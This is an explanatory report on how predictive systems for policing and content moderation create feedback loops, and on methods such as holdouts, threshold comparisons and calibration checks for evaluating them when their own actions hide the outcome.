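Semsar and colleagues recently compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes were densest, in a simulation of 300 days in Baltimore. They used real crime records and assumed that each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of noticing a crime there. Over time, all the methods concentrated officers in fewer places. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. Semsar and colleagues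 warn that its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period, although on one measure a map based on the past month's crimes changed faster still. In some settings, the methods drifted towards over-policing white neighbourhoods. This kind of feedback loop can amplify existing differences in recorded crime between districts, and it can arise even when police use a simple map.

### From street corners to movements

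Three loops can affect a system that looks for movements or viral narratives. The attention loop, in which groups that an operator watches yield more recorded violations, is the closest to the one in the urn. Suppose 2% of posts break a platform's rules, both in groups opposing incinerators and in gardening groups. Reviewers read 10,000 posts from the campaigners and record 200 violations, but read only 1,000 from the gardeners and record 20. A model trained on these counts will treat opposition to incinerators as a sign of danger, and the platform will assign more reviewers to the campaigners' groups. Facebook's count of violent items in Stop the Steal groups could have the same weakness, because a group reaches five such items sooner if somebody checks more of its posts.

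The strength of this loop depends mostly on the proxy label. People notice a riot or a blocked road whether or not software flagged it, so labels based on these events resemble those for burglary in Los Angeles. A moderator's verdict or an intelligence report exists only where somebody looked, as with records of drug crime in Oakland. Designers who avoid rare targets such as riots may therefore end up with the labels that are most easily distorted.

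Platforms can also create the signals they measure. Lum and Isaac recall Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches and predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people blamed Google's own search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu-related queries to people who were not ill. Similarly, after X listed the false Southport name as a trending topic, a system that watched for fast-growing rumours could have measured growth that came partly from the listing. Warning labels may have this effect as well. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which posts with warning labels got more engagement than posts without them, though this may be because platforms label posts that are already popular.

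The suppression loop usually pushes scores down, because successful action prevents the riots that the model would have learned from. Suppose that 12% of groups like the incinerator campaign riot if left alone, that the operator acts on any score above 10%, and that the action prevents half the riots. The developers then retrain the model on data in which only 6% of these groups rioted. The new score is below the threshold, so the operator stops acting and 12% riot again. After the next retraining, the score rises above the threshold and the operator resumes. Each new score matches the previous period's riot rate but is wrong for the next period, because the operator changes course in response to it.

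*Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) finds a related cycle in a mathematical model where police follow slightly out-of-date crime data. They suppress one hot spot but arrive too late to stop another from forming elsewhere. Similarly, copies replaced the first Stop the Steal group after Facebook removed it, though nobody has shown that out-of-date training data were the cause.

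The effects of attention and suppression can also cancel out. If closer monitoring doubles the share of violations that get recorded while demotion halves the number that occur, the number recorded stays the same, and an operator might wrongly conclude that neither had any effect.

In the reaction loop, being flagged changes how a group behaves, so the old signals no longer mean the same thing. After Reddit banned a large number of communities in 2020, top contributors often left and casual users changed the way they wrote, according to research summarised in *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025). A classifier trained on posts from before the ban would then be scoring a different mix of users writing in a different style. In other studies of bans summarised by Tessa and colleagues, many users left or became less toxic, while smaller groups became more toxic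 for a time. Bans may also push behaviour onto other sites, where the first platform's data doesn't capture it.

Protest forecasting looks especially vulnerable to this because it relies heavily on organisers' announcements. If police began using these to stop marches, organisers would have a reason to stop publishing them, especially those planning violence. If 100 peaceful groups and five violent ones publish dates, nearly 5% of the groups publishing are violent. If four of the violent groups then stop publishing, the figure falls to about 1%, and the model would miss most of the cases that justified building it.

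The correction from the urn model works only on the attention loop. A platform that logs how many of each group's posts its reviewers read can calculate violations per post read, and would find the same 2% for campaigners and gardeners. But reweighting the record can't supply the data that is missing because an action prevented a riot or a conversation moved to another service.

### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

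These loops are cases of a more general problem that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalized for machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if making it influences the outcome. Some performative predictions are self-fulfilling. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Others are self-defeating. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of so many drivers taking the route predicted to be fastest that it becomes congested. Fybish and Susnjak's review of 84 works, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), describes both kinds in medicine. Hospitals give extra care to patients likely to be readmitted and so prevent the readmission, while other patients die because doctors, expecting them to die, withdrew life-saving treatment.

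Forecasts of what will spread can be self-fulfilling. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out that a platform that expects a visitor to like a video will display it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

Let *D*(*m*) be the data that result when an operator uses model *m*, and let *L*(*m*, *D*) be the model's average error on data *D*. A model *s* is stable if

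*L*(*s*, *D*(*s*)) ≤ *L*(*m*, *D*(*s*)) for every model *m*.

In other words, after using the model and collecting the results, the developers can't find another model that fits those results better. Retraining gives them the same model again. A model *b* is optimal if

*L*(*b*, *D*(*b*)) ≤ *L*(*m*, *D*(*m*)) for every model *m*.

This compares each model on the data it would itself produce. The developers can't normally make the comparison, because they see only the data from the model they used.

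A model can be stable without being good. Suppose that 5% of a certain type of march turn into riots if the police stay away, but 30% do if officers arrive in riot gear, and that the police send those officers whenever the forecast is above 10%. If a model predicts 30% for every march, the police send the officers and 30% of the marches become riots. The forecast is calibrated, and retraining would not change it. If a model predicts 5% for every march, the police stay away, and that forecast is also calibrated and stable. Out of 100 marches, the first model leads to 30 riots and the second to five. The first model's developers could not learn from its data that the second outcome was possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

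Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Under these conditions, stable and optimal models are also close together. The second condition fails when an operator has a hard threshold, such as sending police only when the score passes 10%, because a small change in the score from 9.9% to 10.1% then changes what happens on the ground.

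The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts could not be accurate, because people would respond to them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that some forecast will still come true if the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps. In the suppression example, the outcome jumps when the forecast rises above 10%. Any forecast of 10% or less leads to 12% of groups rioting, and any higher forecast leads to 6%, so no single forecast is right.

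*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing at random between forecasts. Suppose a model scores 300 groups like the incinerator campaign, randomly giving 200 of them a score just below 10% and the other 100 a score just above it. The operator leaves the 200 alone, and 24 riot. It acts against the 100, and six riot. In total, 30 of the 300 groups riot, or 10%, which matches the average forecast. But the operator has in effect picked which groups to restrict at random. Acting against all 300 would have cut the number of riots to 18, and leaving them all alone would have avoided restricting any peaceful group, but either policy would have made the forecasts look wrong.

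Perdomo proves that such forecasts always exist and that a forecaster can find them efficiently, however people respond. The same paper shows that these forecasts can still be very inaccurate. In one constructed case, a forecast always close to 50% passes every reasonable test of calibration but has an average squared error of about 0.25, the highest possible in that case. Predicting 0 or 1 would have changed the outcomes and reduced the error to 0.01. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) reports a related failure, in which methods for finding stable models converge on the one with the greatest error.

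An operator can become more accurate by fitting its predictions to the world as it is, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing the world to fit its predictions, which they call steering. A platform that predicts a story will not spread can make the prediction true by demoting the story. If a manager rewards the forecasting team for accuracy alone, the team has a reason to prefer forecasts that the platform can make come true.

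### What nobody has measured in movements

None of these studies follows a system that flags movements or viral narratives through several rounds of action and retraining. The mathematics shows that acting on predictions can distort later ones, and the policing simulations show that it would do so under stated assumptions about patrols. The studies of bans measure how people reacted, but not how those reactions affected the next model. The EMBERS scores show very little about what would have happened if police had acted on each warning.

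Tessa and colleagues find the same gap in research on content moderation, most of which studies interventions without accounting for earlier decisions. Their simulations suggest that feedback can be useful. They tested moderators that repeatedly check a platform's state, predict the effects of several possible actions, and adjust. Compared with simpler strategies, these moderators kept the platform closer to its targets, used severe measures more selectively, and recovered better after a sudden surge of harmful posts. But the simulated moderators could observe how much harm there was, while a real platform has to estimate it with classifiers and reviewers that rely on data shaped by the platform's past decisions.

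The loops could be weaker for movements than for patrols, because journalists and bystanders also record riots. They could also be stronger, because a platform can change within hours both what its staff see and what its users do. To find out, researchers would need to know how much attention each group received, including groups that were never flagged. Without that information, they can't tell whether a rise in recorded violations means that a movement's members are breaking more rules or that more people are reading their posts.

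## How can a system be tested when its own action removes the outcome?

Statisticians describe each flagged group as having two potential outcomes. *Y*(1) is what happens if the operator acts, and *Y*(0) is what happens if it doesn't. Each equals 1 if there is a riot and 0 if there isn't. The no-action probability is the chance that *Y*(0) equals 1. Only one outcome can be observed for each group, so when the operator acts on an alarm, nobody can observe *Y*(0), which would show whether the alarm was right.

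| | Would have rioted if left alone | Would have stayed quiet if left alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Riots after the action | The action failed | The action provoked a riot |
| Stays quiet after the action | The action worked | The alarm was false |

The operator sees what a group does after being removed, but never what it would have done otherwise. If a platform removes the incinerator group and nothing happens, the removal may have worked or the alarm may have been false, as with Facebook's restrictions on the Patriot Party. A riot after the removal would also be ambiguous, because the group might have rioted anyway or rioted because of the removal.

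### Hidden outcomes and disputed ones

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates the effects of intervention from other faults in the data developers use to train and test models. Two of these faults matter here and need different remedies.

One problem is selective labels, where earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes working for a company that made very small loans, with human loan officers approving or refusing each application. D'Amour could easily check a new AI system's decisions when it rejected applicants the officers had approved, because those applicants had either repaid or defaulted. When the AI would have approved applicants the officers had refused, there was no repayment record to check. Stripe, a payments company, similarly tells merchants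 in its documentation that they can't know which blocked payments would have turned out to be fraudulent.

When a lender refuses a loan, the repayment record is blank, so the developer can at least see that an outcome is missing. If a system demotes a group after an alarm and the next two weeks are quiet, however, the result looks like any other data point. A developer who records it as "no riot" has put the outcome with the demotion, *Y*(1), in a column meant for the outcome without it, *Y*(0).

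The other fault is that people may disagree about what counts as harm. If an unauthorised but peaceful march to the incinerator follows the alarm, a holdout can't settle whether the alarm was right. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the oracle test, in which one imagines a model that predicts the chosen label perfectly and asks what concerns remain. If the label is a moderator's verdict, an operator with a perfect model still wouldn't know whether anyone would get hurt. The remedy is to define the target event before the test begins.

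### What the records can rule out

Suppose a police force receives 1,000 alarms in a year, each about a different group, acts on all of them, and sees five riots. If acting never causes a riot, those five groups would have rioted anyway, so the no-action rate (the share of groups that would riot if left alone) is at least 0.5%. The other 995 groups might or might not have rioted if left alone, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 100%, and the action may have prevented anywhere from 0 to 995 riots.

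The records do limit which combinations of the two unknowns are possible. If *p* is the rate without action and *e* is the fraction by which intervention reduces it, then *p* × (1 − *e*) must equal the observed rate of 0.5%.

| If the action prevents | The no-action rate must have been |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.5% |
| Half the riots | 1% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.5% | 100% |

A chief who believes the action is extremely effective can therefore conclude that the alarms were extremely accurate. The five riots are consistent with that conclusion, but equally consistent with nearly every alarm being false and the action being useless. If we no longer assume that acting never causes a riot, the range widens slightly, to 0%–100%, because officers might have provoked all five.

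The same gap appears when an operator considers replacing its system. Suppose a new model would have left alone 300 of the 1,000 groups, none of which rioted after the police acted. Switching to it could have led to anywhere from no extra riots to 300. D'Amour explains that this uncertainty is proportional to the share of cases in which the existing system acted and the new one would not have. So the records are least informative about more lenient systems, which an operator worried about false alarms would want to try.

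### What a holdout buys

The direct way to learn about *Y*(0) is to leave some flagged groups alone. If the operator chooses them at random, they should resemble the groups it acts against, apart from chance differences. But when harm is rare, a small holdout will include few harmful cases, if any, so the estimated rate of harm will depend heavily on chance.

Suppose the force takes no action on 100 alarms and none of those groups riots. The riot rate without action could still be about 3%, because a rate that high would have a 5% chance of producing no riots in 100 cases. That may still be precise enough for some decisions. If a riot does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 2, an action that prevents half the harm of a riot is worthwhile only when the riot rate is above 4%. The result would therefore count against acting on every alarm, though some individual alarms might still deserve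 action.

More precise estimates require far more cases. The calculations below assume that each group's outcome is independent of the others and use the platform's precision of 1.8% as the outcome rate without action.

| Purpose | Cases needed |
| --- | --- |
| Measure the no-action rate to within half a percentage point | About 2,700 held out |
| Detect an action that prevents half the harm | About 2,600 held out and 2,600 acted on |
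| Detect an action that prevents a tenth | About 81,000 held out and 81,000 acted on |

The first figure comes from the usual formula for a 95% margin of error, 1.96² × 0.018 × 0.982 ÷ 0.005². The other two give the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A platform with 1,018 alarms a month that held out one in ten would need more than two years to measure the no-action rate. To show that a mild action such as demotion prevents a tenth of the harm, it would have to hold out half its alarms for about 13 years, and both the platform and the movements would have changed by then.

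Researchers usually measure something more frequent than violence, such as later rule-breaking or the number of people who see a post. This makes the experiment feasible, but the operator has to assume that violence falls when the measured outcome does.

### Scoring without acting

Before launch, an operator can run a system and record its scores without showing them to anyone, while ordinary work continues. Police in Plainfield did this by accident when they bought crime predictions and didn't use them. A deliberate trial needs no complicated statistics if the trial period resembles the period of actual use.

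In 2014 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development proposed such a test for a model that scored children's risk of abuse or neglect. The model had an AUC of 76% on past records of 57,986 children. The ministry wanted to score newborns and watch for two years to see whether those with high scores came to harm. VINE's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* gives the number of children as 60,000.

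*Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022) reports that Anne Tolley, the new minister, took the proposal to mean withholding help from children in danger. She wrote "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" on the briefing paper, stopped the work and released the paper to the media. The ministry had not intended to withhold anything. Tim Dare, the ethicist who had reviewed the model, said the study would not have changed the services the children received. The ministry had also asked for its ethics application to be heard in secret, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*, and this probably made the reaction worse.

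Dare was right that silent running need not put anyone in more danger than before. But once a score exists, leaving a high-scoring child to the ordinary services can look like neglect, especially if the child is later hurt. An operator could reduce this problem by sealing the scores until the trial ends, so that no official is in the position of knowing about a danger and doing nothing. It would also have to explain this publicly before the trial starts.

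Silent running measures the rate of harm under existing practice, which for a protest includes ordinary policing. It can't show whether acting on the alarms would help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from education with different results. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropout suggested that it had little or no effect on pupils' success. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial of an advising programme that used student data found a rise of seven percentage points in graduation rates.

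### Random exceptions

After launch, the operator can choose not to act on a random share of alarms. Stripe can test its fraud models in a similar way, as Manapat explains in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*. The models block payments that look fraudulent, and if Stripe randomly lets some of those payments through, it can see how many were really fraudulent.

The operator can make exceptions more often at some scores than at others, as long as it records each case's chance of becoming one. Suppose a platform has 800 low-scoring alarms and 200 high-scoring ones, each about a different group. It leaves alone 160 of the low-scoring groups (20%) and 10 of the high-scoring ones (5%). One of the 160 groups and two of the 10 go on to riot. The raw rate is 3 in 170, or 1.8%. But each low-scoring exception represents five groups and each high-scoring one represents 20, so the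 estimate for all 1,000 alarms is 45 riots (5 + 40), or 4.5%. With only three observed riots, that estimate is very uncertain. Manapat argues that these weights let a company use its limited "reversal budget" where the information is most valuable.

Flagged groups that staff chose to leave alone can't replace a randomly chosen comparison group, because staff presumably left alone the ones that looked less dangerous. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about medical risk scores, using the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. It proposes retraining the score on randomly chosen patients whom doctors treat without seeing a score, so that the score doesn't fall just because treatment worked.

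A larger holdout makes the score more accurate but leaves more patients without the score's benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total cost with a well-chosen holdout grows no faster than the population size to the power of two-thirds. A population eight times as large would then have about four times the total cost, or half as much per person. Holdouts therefore suit a platform with a billion users better than a police force with 50 alarms a year.

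Facebook ran an experiment of this kind when it switched off the algorithm that ranked posts in its feed. People hid 50% more posts, according to Social Media Today's *So what have we learned from the latest disclosure of internal Facebook*. Hiding a post, unlike a riot, is common enough to measure quickly, but it is a weak proxy for violence. The increase is also harder to interpret because, without the algorithm, hiding one post no longer reduced the chance of seeing similar ones.

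### Randomising the advice

Where the law requires a person to decide, researchers can randomise whether that person sees the AI's recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to require cash bail from arrested people. In about half of 1,891 cases, the judge received scores for the person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and a recommendation based on those scores.

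Cash bail may change what a person does, so the study could not observe how defendants given cash bail would have behaved without it. But the comparison doesn't require that information. Suppose two teams of reviewers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned alarms, each about one group, and that an unknown number *q* of each team's groups would riot if left alone. The team that sees the AI's score acts on 300 alarms, and four of the groups it leaves alone riot. The team without the score acts on 200, and ten of the groups it leaves alone riot.

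| | With the score | Without the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acted on | 300 | 200 |
| Missed riots | 4 | 10 |
| Dangerous groups acted on | *q* − 4 | *q* − 10 |
| Needless actions | 304 − *q* | 210 − *q* |

Subtracting one column from the other removes *q*, so the effect of the score can be calculated without knowing the total number of needless actions. The score led reviewers to act on six more dangerous groups and 94 more harmless ones. Whether that trade was worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed riot is than a needless action. The force could also compare the total number of riots in each set, including those that followed an action, to see whether showing the score reduced violence.

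In Dane County, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, partly because they changed few of them. The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and 75% after seeing it. Following the recommendations automatically would have made the decisions worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would not have offended.

The design assumes that the score affects the outcome only through the decision. An officer who tells an organiser "our system has flagged you" breaks that assumption, because the remark may change what the group does even if the police take no further action.

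### Just above and just below the threshold

A group that scores 0.101 is probably very similar to one that scores 0.099, but an operator with a threshold of 0.10 acts against only the first. Comparing such groups approximates a randomized experiment while still letting the operator act against every group it normally would.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used this method on 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. Cheng worked for Meta. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if its score passed one threshold, and deleted it and warned its author if the score passed a higher one.

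A comment's score didn't fully determine whether it was deleted, because user reports could get a lower-scoring comment removed and other systems could keep a higher-scoring one up. The researchers therefore divided the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold makes deletion 40 percentage points more likely and reduces later violations by 0.04 per user, deletion itself reduces them by 0.1 per user.

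Deleting a first-time offender's comment reduced the number of their comments hidden or deleted in the following week by about 0.12, from an average of 0.23 among users just below the threshold. The reduction lasted at least four weeks, while their overall posting recovered. Deleting a comment in a thread with 20 or fewer earlier comments reduced the number of later comments hidden or deleted there by about 0.9, from an average of 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on later behaviour.

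This is some of the best evidence on automated moderation, but it applies only to comments near the thresholds. Deleting a comment that scored far higher might have a different effect. Comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden already, so the study compared deletion with hiding, not with leaving the comment alone. It measured how often Facebook later acted against people's comments, which is a proxy for rule-breaking and is weak evidence about violence outside Facebook.

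When a system flags groups, those just below the threshold are especially useful for testing it, because the operator leaves them alone and can see how many riot. If few do, the operator has a reason to raise the threshold. Comparing them with groups just above the threshold fails if staff adjust scores to push particular groups over it, or if another measure starts at the same score. Small samples are also a problem. Facebook had hundreds of thousands of comments near its thresholds, while the platform with 1,018 alarms a month might have 50 groups in a comparable range.

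### One place at a time

Some actions can't be limited to one group of people. For example, a change to how a platform ranks posts usually covers a whole country. The operator can introduce such a change in a few places first and compare them with places that don't have it yet. This comparison assumes that outcomes in the two sets of places would have followed similar trends without the change.

In an undated internal post, Facebook staff described plans to test demoting posts that had passed through long chains of shares. One comment said the company had already launched this in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had seen it reduce inflammatory content. Another pointed out that the data linking long chains with misinformation came only from the United States.

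Companies usually start such rollouts where the trouble is worst, which makes the results misleading. Suppose a country averages ten violent incidents a month, has 20 in March, and gets the new measure in April. If the count returns to ten in April, the measure will seem to have halved the violence even if it did nothing. Other changes may also happen at the same time. Liu and colleagues report that the number of people jailed before trial in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state adopted risk scores, but warn that the effect of such scores is hard to separate from that of wider reforms.

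Randomising the order in which places receive the measure solves most of this problem. But with 20 regions and a handful of riots, chance could still produce almost any result. And once the rollout ends, no untreated places remain for comparison.

### Lenient and strict reviewers

Many organisations already have a natural experiment in the differences between their reviewers. If cases reach reviewers at random and some reviewers act more often than others, a lenient reviewer might have left alone a group that a strict one suppressed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) used this variation, in a method called contraction, to compare human decisions with a model's on data from criminal justice, health care and insurance.

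Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 alarms at random. The lenient one leaves 900 groups alone, of which 18 riot. The strict one leaves 700 alone, of which ten riot. To compare a model with the strict reviewer using only observed outcomes, the researcher takes the lenient reviewer's 900 groups and removes the 200 that the model scored highest. If six of the remaining 700 rioted, the model did better than the strict reviewer.

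The same figures narrow the range for the no-action rate. Apart from sampling error, the rate for the lenient reviewer's alarms is between 1.8% (18 in 1,000), if none of the 100 suppressed groups would have rioted, and 11.8% (118 in 1,000), if all of them would have. The strict reviewer's alarms alone would give a range of 1% to 31%.

Getting a single number requires a further assumption. Chen, Li and Mao (2023) show in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that, among cases with the same recorded facts, those in which the choice of reviewer matters most must be no more or less dangerous than the others. They call this overly strong and calculate ranges instead. The assumption seems unlikely to hold for movements, because reviewers will tend to disagree about borderline groups and agree about clearly dangerous ones, such as those whose posts ask for petrol.

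De-Arteaga and colleagues point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections fail for groups that alarm every reviewer. The corrections assume that every case had some chance of an observed outcome. Without that chance, researchers have to fill the gap with assumptions. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a bail study that simulated several possibilities for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging (2026) compared five ways of handling unseen outcomes in Pennsylvania bail cases. No data could show which method was right, yet the choice of method sometimes affected a model's predictions more than the type of model did.

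Random assignment is also rarer in police work than in courts. If a supervisor gives the most worrying groups to the most experienced analyst, and that analyst is also the strictest, strictness will look dangerous because the strictest analyst's groups were more worrying to begin with.

### Asking a panel instead

An operator can avoid the missing outcome by testing the system against people's judgments instead. It might ask experts whether each flagged group was dangerous, or ask fact-checkers whether a story was false. Their verdicts don't depend on whether the operator acted, so acting early doesn't remove them. Meta's precision figures are based on such verdicts.

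The method works better for questions about the post itself than for questions about what a group would have done, since the experts can't see *Y*(0) either. Guerdan and colleagues note that verdicts can also vary with who the raters are, how much context they have and how the instructions are worded. De-Arteaga and colleagues have proposed using the experts' verdict as the missing label where they consistently agree, which is reasonable if experts who agree are usually right. But if they all mistakenly find angry slogans alarming, their shared mistake will end up in the training data.

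An operator could first test the panel's experts on 200 groups that it had left alone, showing them only the posts from before the alarm. If they can't distinguish the groups that rioted from those that didn't, their opinions about suppressed groups are worth very little. The test would be fairer if the operator had chosen those 200 at random, which again requires a small holdout.

### When the groups are connected

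The notation *Y*(0) treats a group's outcome as depending only on what the operator does to that group. Statisticians call this assumption "no interference", and D'Amour lists it among the conditions of Ben-Michael and colleagues' method. Movements often violate it because people belong to several groups at once and move between them.

Suppose a platform removes 100 groups at random and leaves another 100 alone for comparison, and that 12 in each set would riot if it did nothing. Removal makes the angriest members join the groups that remain, so six of the removed groups riot, along with 18 in the comparison set. The total is still 24 riots, because removal only moved six of them from one set to the other. But the platform compares the two sets and wrongly concludes that removal prevents two-thirds of riots.

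Interference can also hide a benefit. On Facebook, deleting a comment reduced later violations even by other people in the same thread. If demotion calms a group's members and they also post in a held-out group, both groups may become more peaceful, and the difference between them will understate the effect of demotion.

Outcomes for connected groups may not be independent, so the usual remedy is to randomise whole clusters and give every group in a cluster the same treatment. For example, all the groups opposing incinerators in one region might form a cluster. Manapat describes a simpler version of the problem in payments, where one person's transactions are clearly not independent, and suggests first deciding which events are independent.

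Clustering reduces the effective sample size. If each cluster contains *m* groups and the correlation between their outcomes is *r*, the operator needs about 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r* times as many cases. With 20 groups per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, that is 2.9 times as many, or about 7,800 cases instead of 2,700. In a national movement like Stop the Steal, almost every group may belong to one cluster, which would leave the operator with a sample of one.

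### Is it right to let an alarm run?

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give two reasons why platforms avoid randomised tests of moderation: content left up may hurt people, and malicious users may exploit the exceptions. A platform can manage the second problem by publishing the design and keeping the list of exceptions secret. The first is a serious objection. New Zealand's Children's Commissioner, who also understood the newborn study to involve standing back from children at high risk, said that "no ethics committee in New Zealand is going to wear that". A holdout does involve standing back, so the same objection applies to it.

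Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a holdout "appears ethically tenuous" but argue that refusing one is often worse. A holdout limits the harm to the people in it, while errors in a score that nobody can correct affect everyone who is scored. The argument is stronger when nobody knows whether the action helps. An operator that suppresses every flagged group is also experimenting on people, but without a comparison group or an end date, so it won't learn whether suppression helps.

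The medical comparison is imperfect. A pregnant patient in a holdout bears the risk herself and could be asked for consent. When a platform leaves an angry group alone, the people at risk may be worshippers at a mosque who don't know about the experiment. The group itself usually benefits, because 98 of every 100 flagged groups are harmless and those in the holdout avoid a wrongful restriction.

The operator can estimate how much harm the test allows. Among 2,700 held-out groups, about 49 would riot if the riot rate without action is 1.8%. If acting would have prevented half of those riots, the test allows about 24 preventable riots and spares about 2,650 harmless groups. If a riot causes 100 units of harm and a false alarm causes 2, the test allows 2,400 units and avoids 5,300, so leaving the groups alone is better even before counting what the operator learns. If a riot causes 1,000 units,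 the test allows 24,000 and avoids 5,300, so what the operator learns would have to be worth the difference of 18,700 units.

This suggests limiting holdouts to cases where a reasonable person could believe that acting does more harm than good. A group with a high score and angry slogans might qualify, but a post that names a mosque, a time and a weapon does not, and police should act on it regardless of the experiment.

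During the test, the operator can also remove a group from the holdout as soon as specific evidence of violence appears, then calculate the riot rate both with and without counting the removed groups as riots. This makes the test much safer and only slightly less precise. If 12 of 1,000 held-out groups riot and police step in against another eight, the riot rate without action is between 1.2% and 2.0%.

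Another option is to randomise between two acceptable actions. Police who expect a tense march could decide at random whether to keep officers in riot gear visible or out of sight nearby. Nobody goes unprotected, and the force learns whether visible riot gear provokes people. It doesn't learn what would have happened with no police at all, though it may never have intended to test that.

### Which test suits which action

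The choice of test depends mainly on how severe the action is, how many cases there are, and whether the operator can apply the action to one group without affecting another.

| Action | Most suitable test | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal alert or closer watching | Silent running, then randomising whether reviewers see the score | Reviewers may ignore the score |
| Referral to a platform or local force | Random assignment to lenient and strict reviewers | Some cases alarm every reviewer |
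| Label or demotion of a post | Randomised holdout | Violence is too rare to measure directly |
| Demotion of a group | Holdout of whole clusters | Few independent clusters |
| Limits on invitations or changes to ranking | Staggered rollout in random order | Few regions, and movements cross their borders |
| Removal | Comparison at the threshold | Members move to other groups |
| Warning or visit | Randomising between two forms of contact | No measure of leaving people alone |
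| Police deployment | Randomising between two acceptable deployments | Few marches, each different |
| Ban on gathering | None that is both safe and informative | Every banned march leaves a blank |

Expert panels are better suited to judging viral stories than groups, because a fact-checker can eventually establish whether a story is true, such as a claim that ash from an incinerator poisoned the water. The best available evidence for judging a ban on a march is probably how similar marches went where officials allowed them. But officials tend to allow the marches that worry them least, so this comparison will probably make the banned marches look safer than they would have been.

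## Can the probabilities be calibrated?

Holdouts and similar tests estimate what share of a set of flagged groups would riot if the operator did nothing. The decision rule compares a threshold with that probability for a single group, so the individual scores must be accurate too. If groups that score 20% would riot only 2% of the time, an operator with a threshold of 17% will act against all of them and do more harm than good, even if the system ranks every group in the right order.

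### Checking a forecaster

To check calibration, an evaluator groups past forecasts by stated probability and compares each group's average forecast with the share of its events that happened. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) does this for a language model that had estimated its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometry. These conjectures are very different from riots, but their outcomes are unusually clear.

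| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average forecast | Share solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model's average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine conjectures, or 10%. Its forecasts still tended to be higher for the conjectures it solved, with an AUC of about 71%. This ability to separate events from non-events is called discrimination, and a forecaster can have it without being calibrated.

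The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower is better. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and the model scored 0.351. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use a standard formula to split the score into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

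Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies in each band, so zero means perfect calibration. Resolution measures discrimination by how far the observed frequencies in the bands differ from the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, which the forecaster cannot influence. For the conjectures, the table gives 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350, which matches the published score apart from a small grouping error. Most of that total is the 0.267 from poor calibration.

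A forecaster who said 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored 0.093. That forecaster would be perfectly calibrated but would know nothing about any particular conjecture. The same problem arises with movements. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 new groups will riot if left alone, and compare three forecasters:

| Forecast | Calibrated? | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% for every group | No | 0.0200 |
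| 2% for every group | Yes | 0.0196 |
| 20% for 50 groups, of which 10 riot, and about 1% for the other 950, of which 10 riot | Yes | 0.0179 |

If a riot does 100 units of harm, a false alarm does 2, and acting halves the harm from a riot, the threshold for action is again 4%. The forecaster who always says 2% never triggers action. The third forecaster triggers action against 50 groups, which prevents 500 units of harm and causes 80 through false alarms. Yet the two forecasters' Brier scores differ by less than 0.002, so a low Brier score for a rare event is, on its own, very weak evidence that a vendor's forecasts can guide decisions about when to act.

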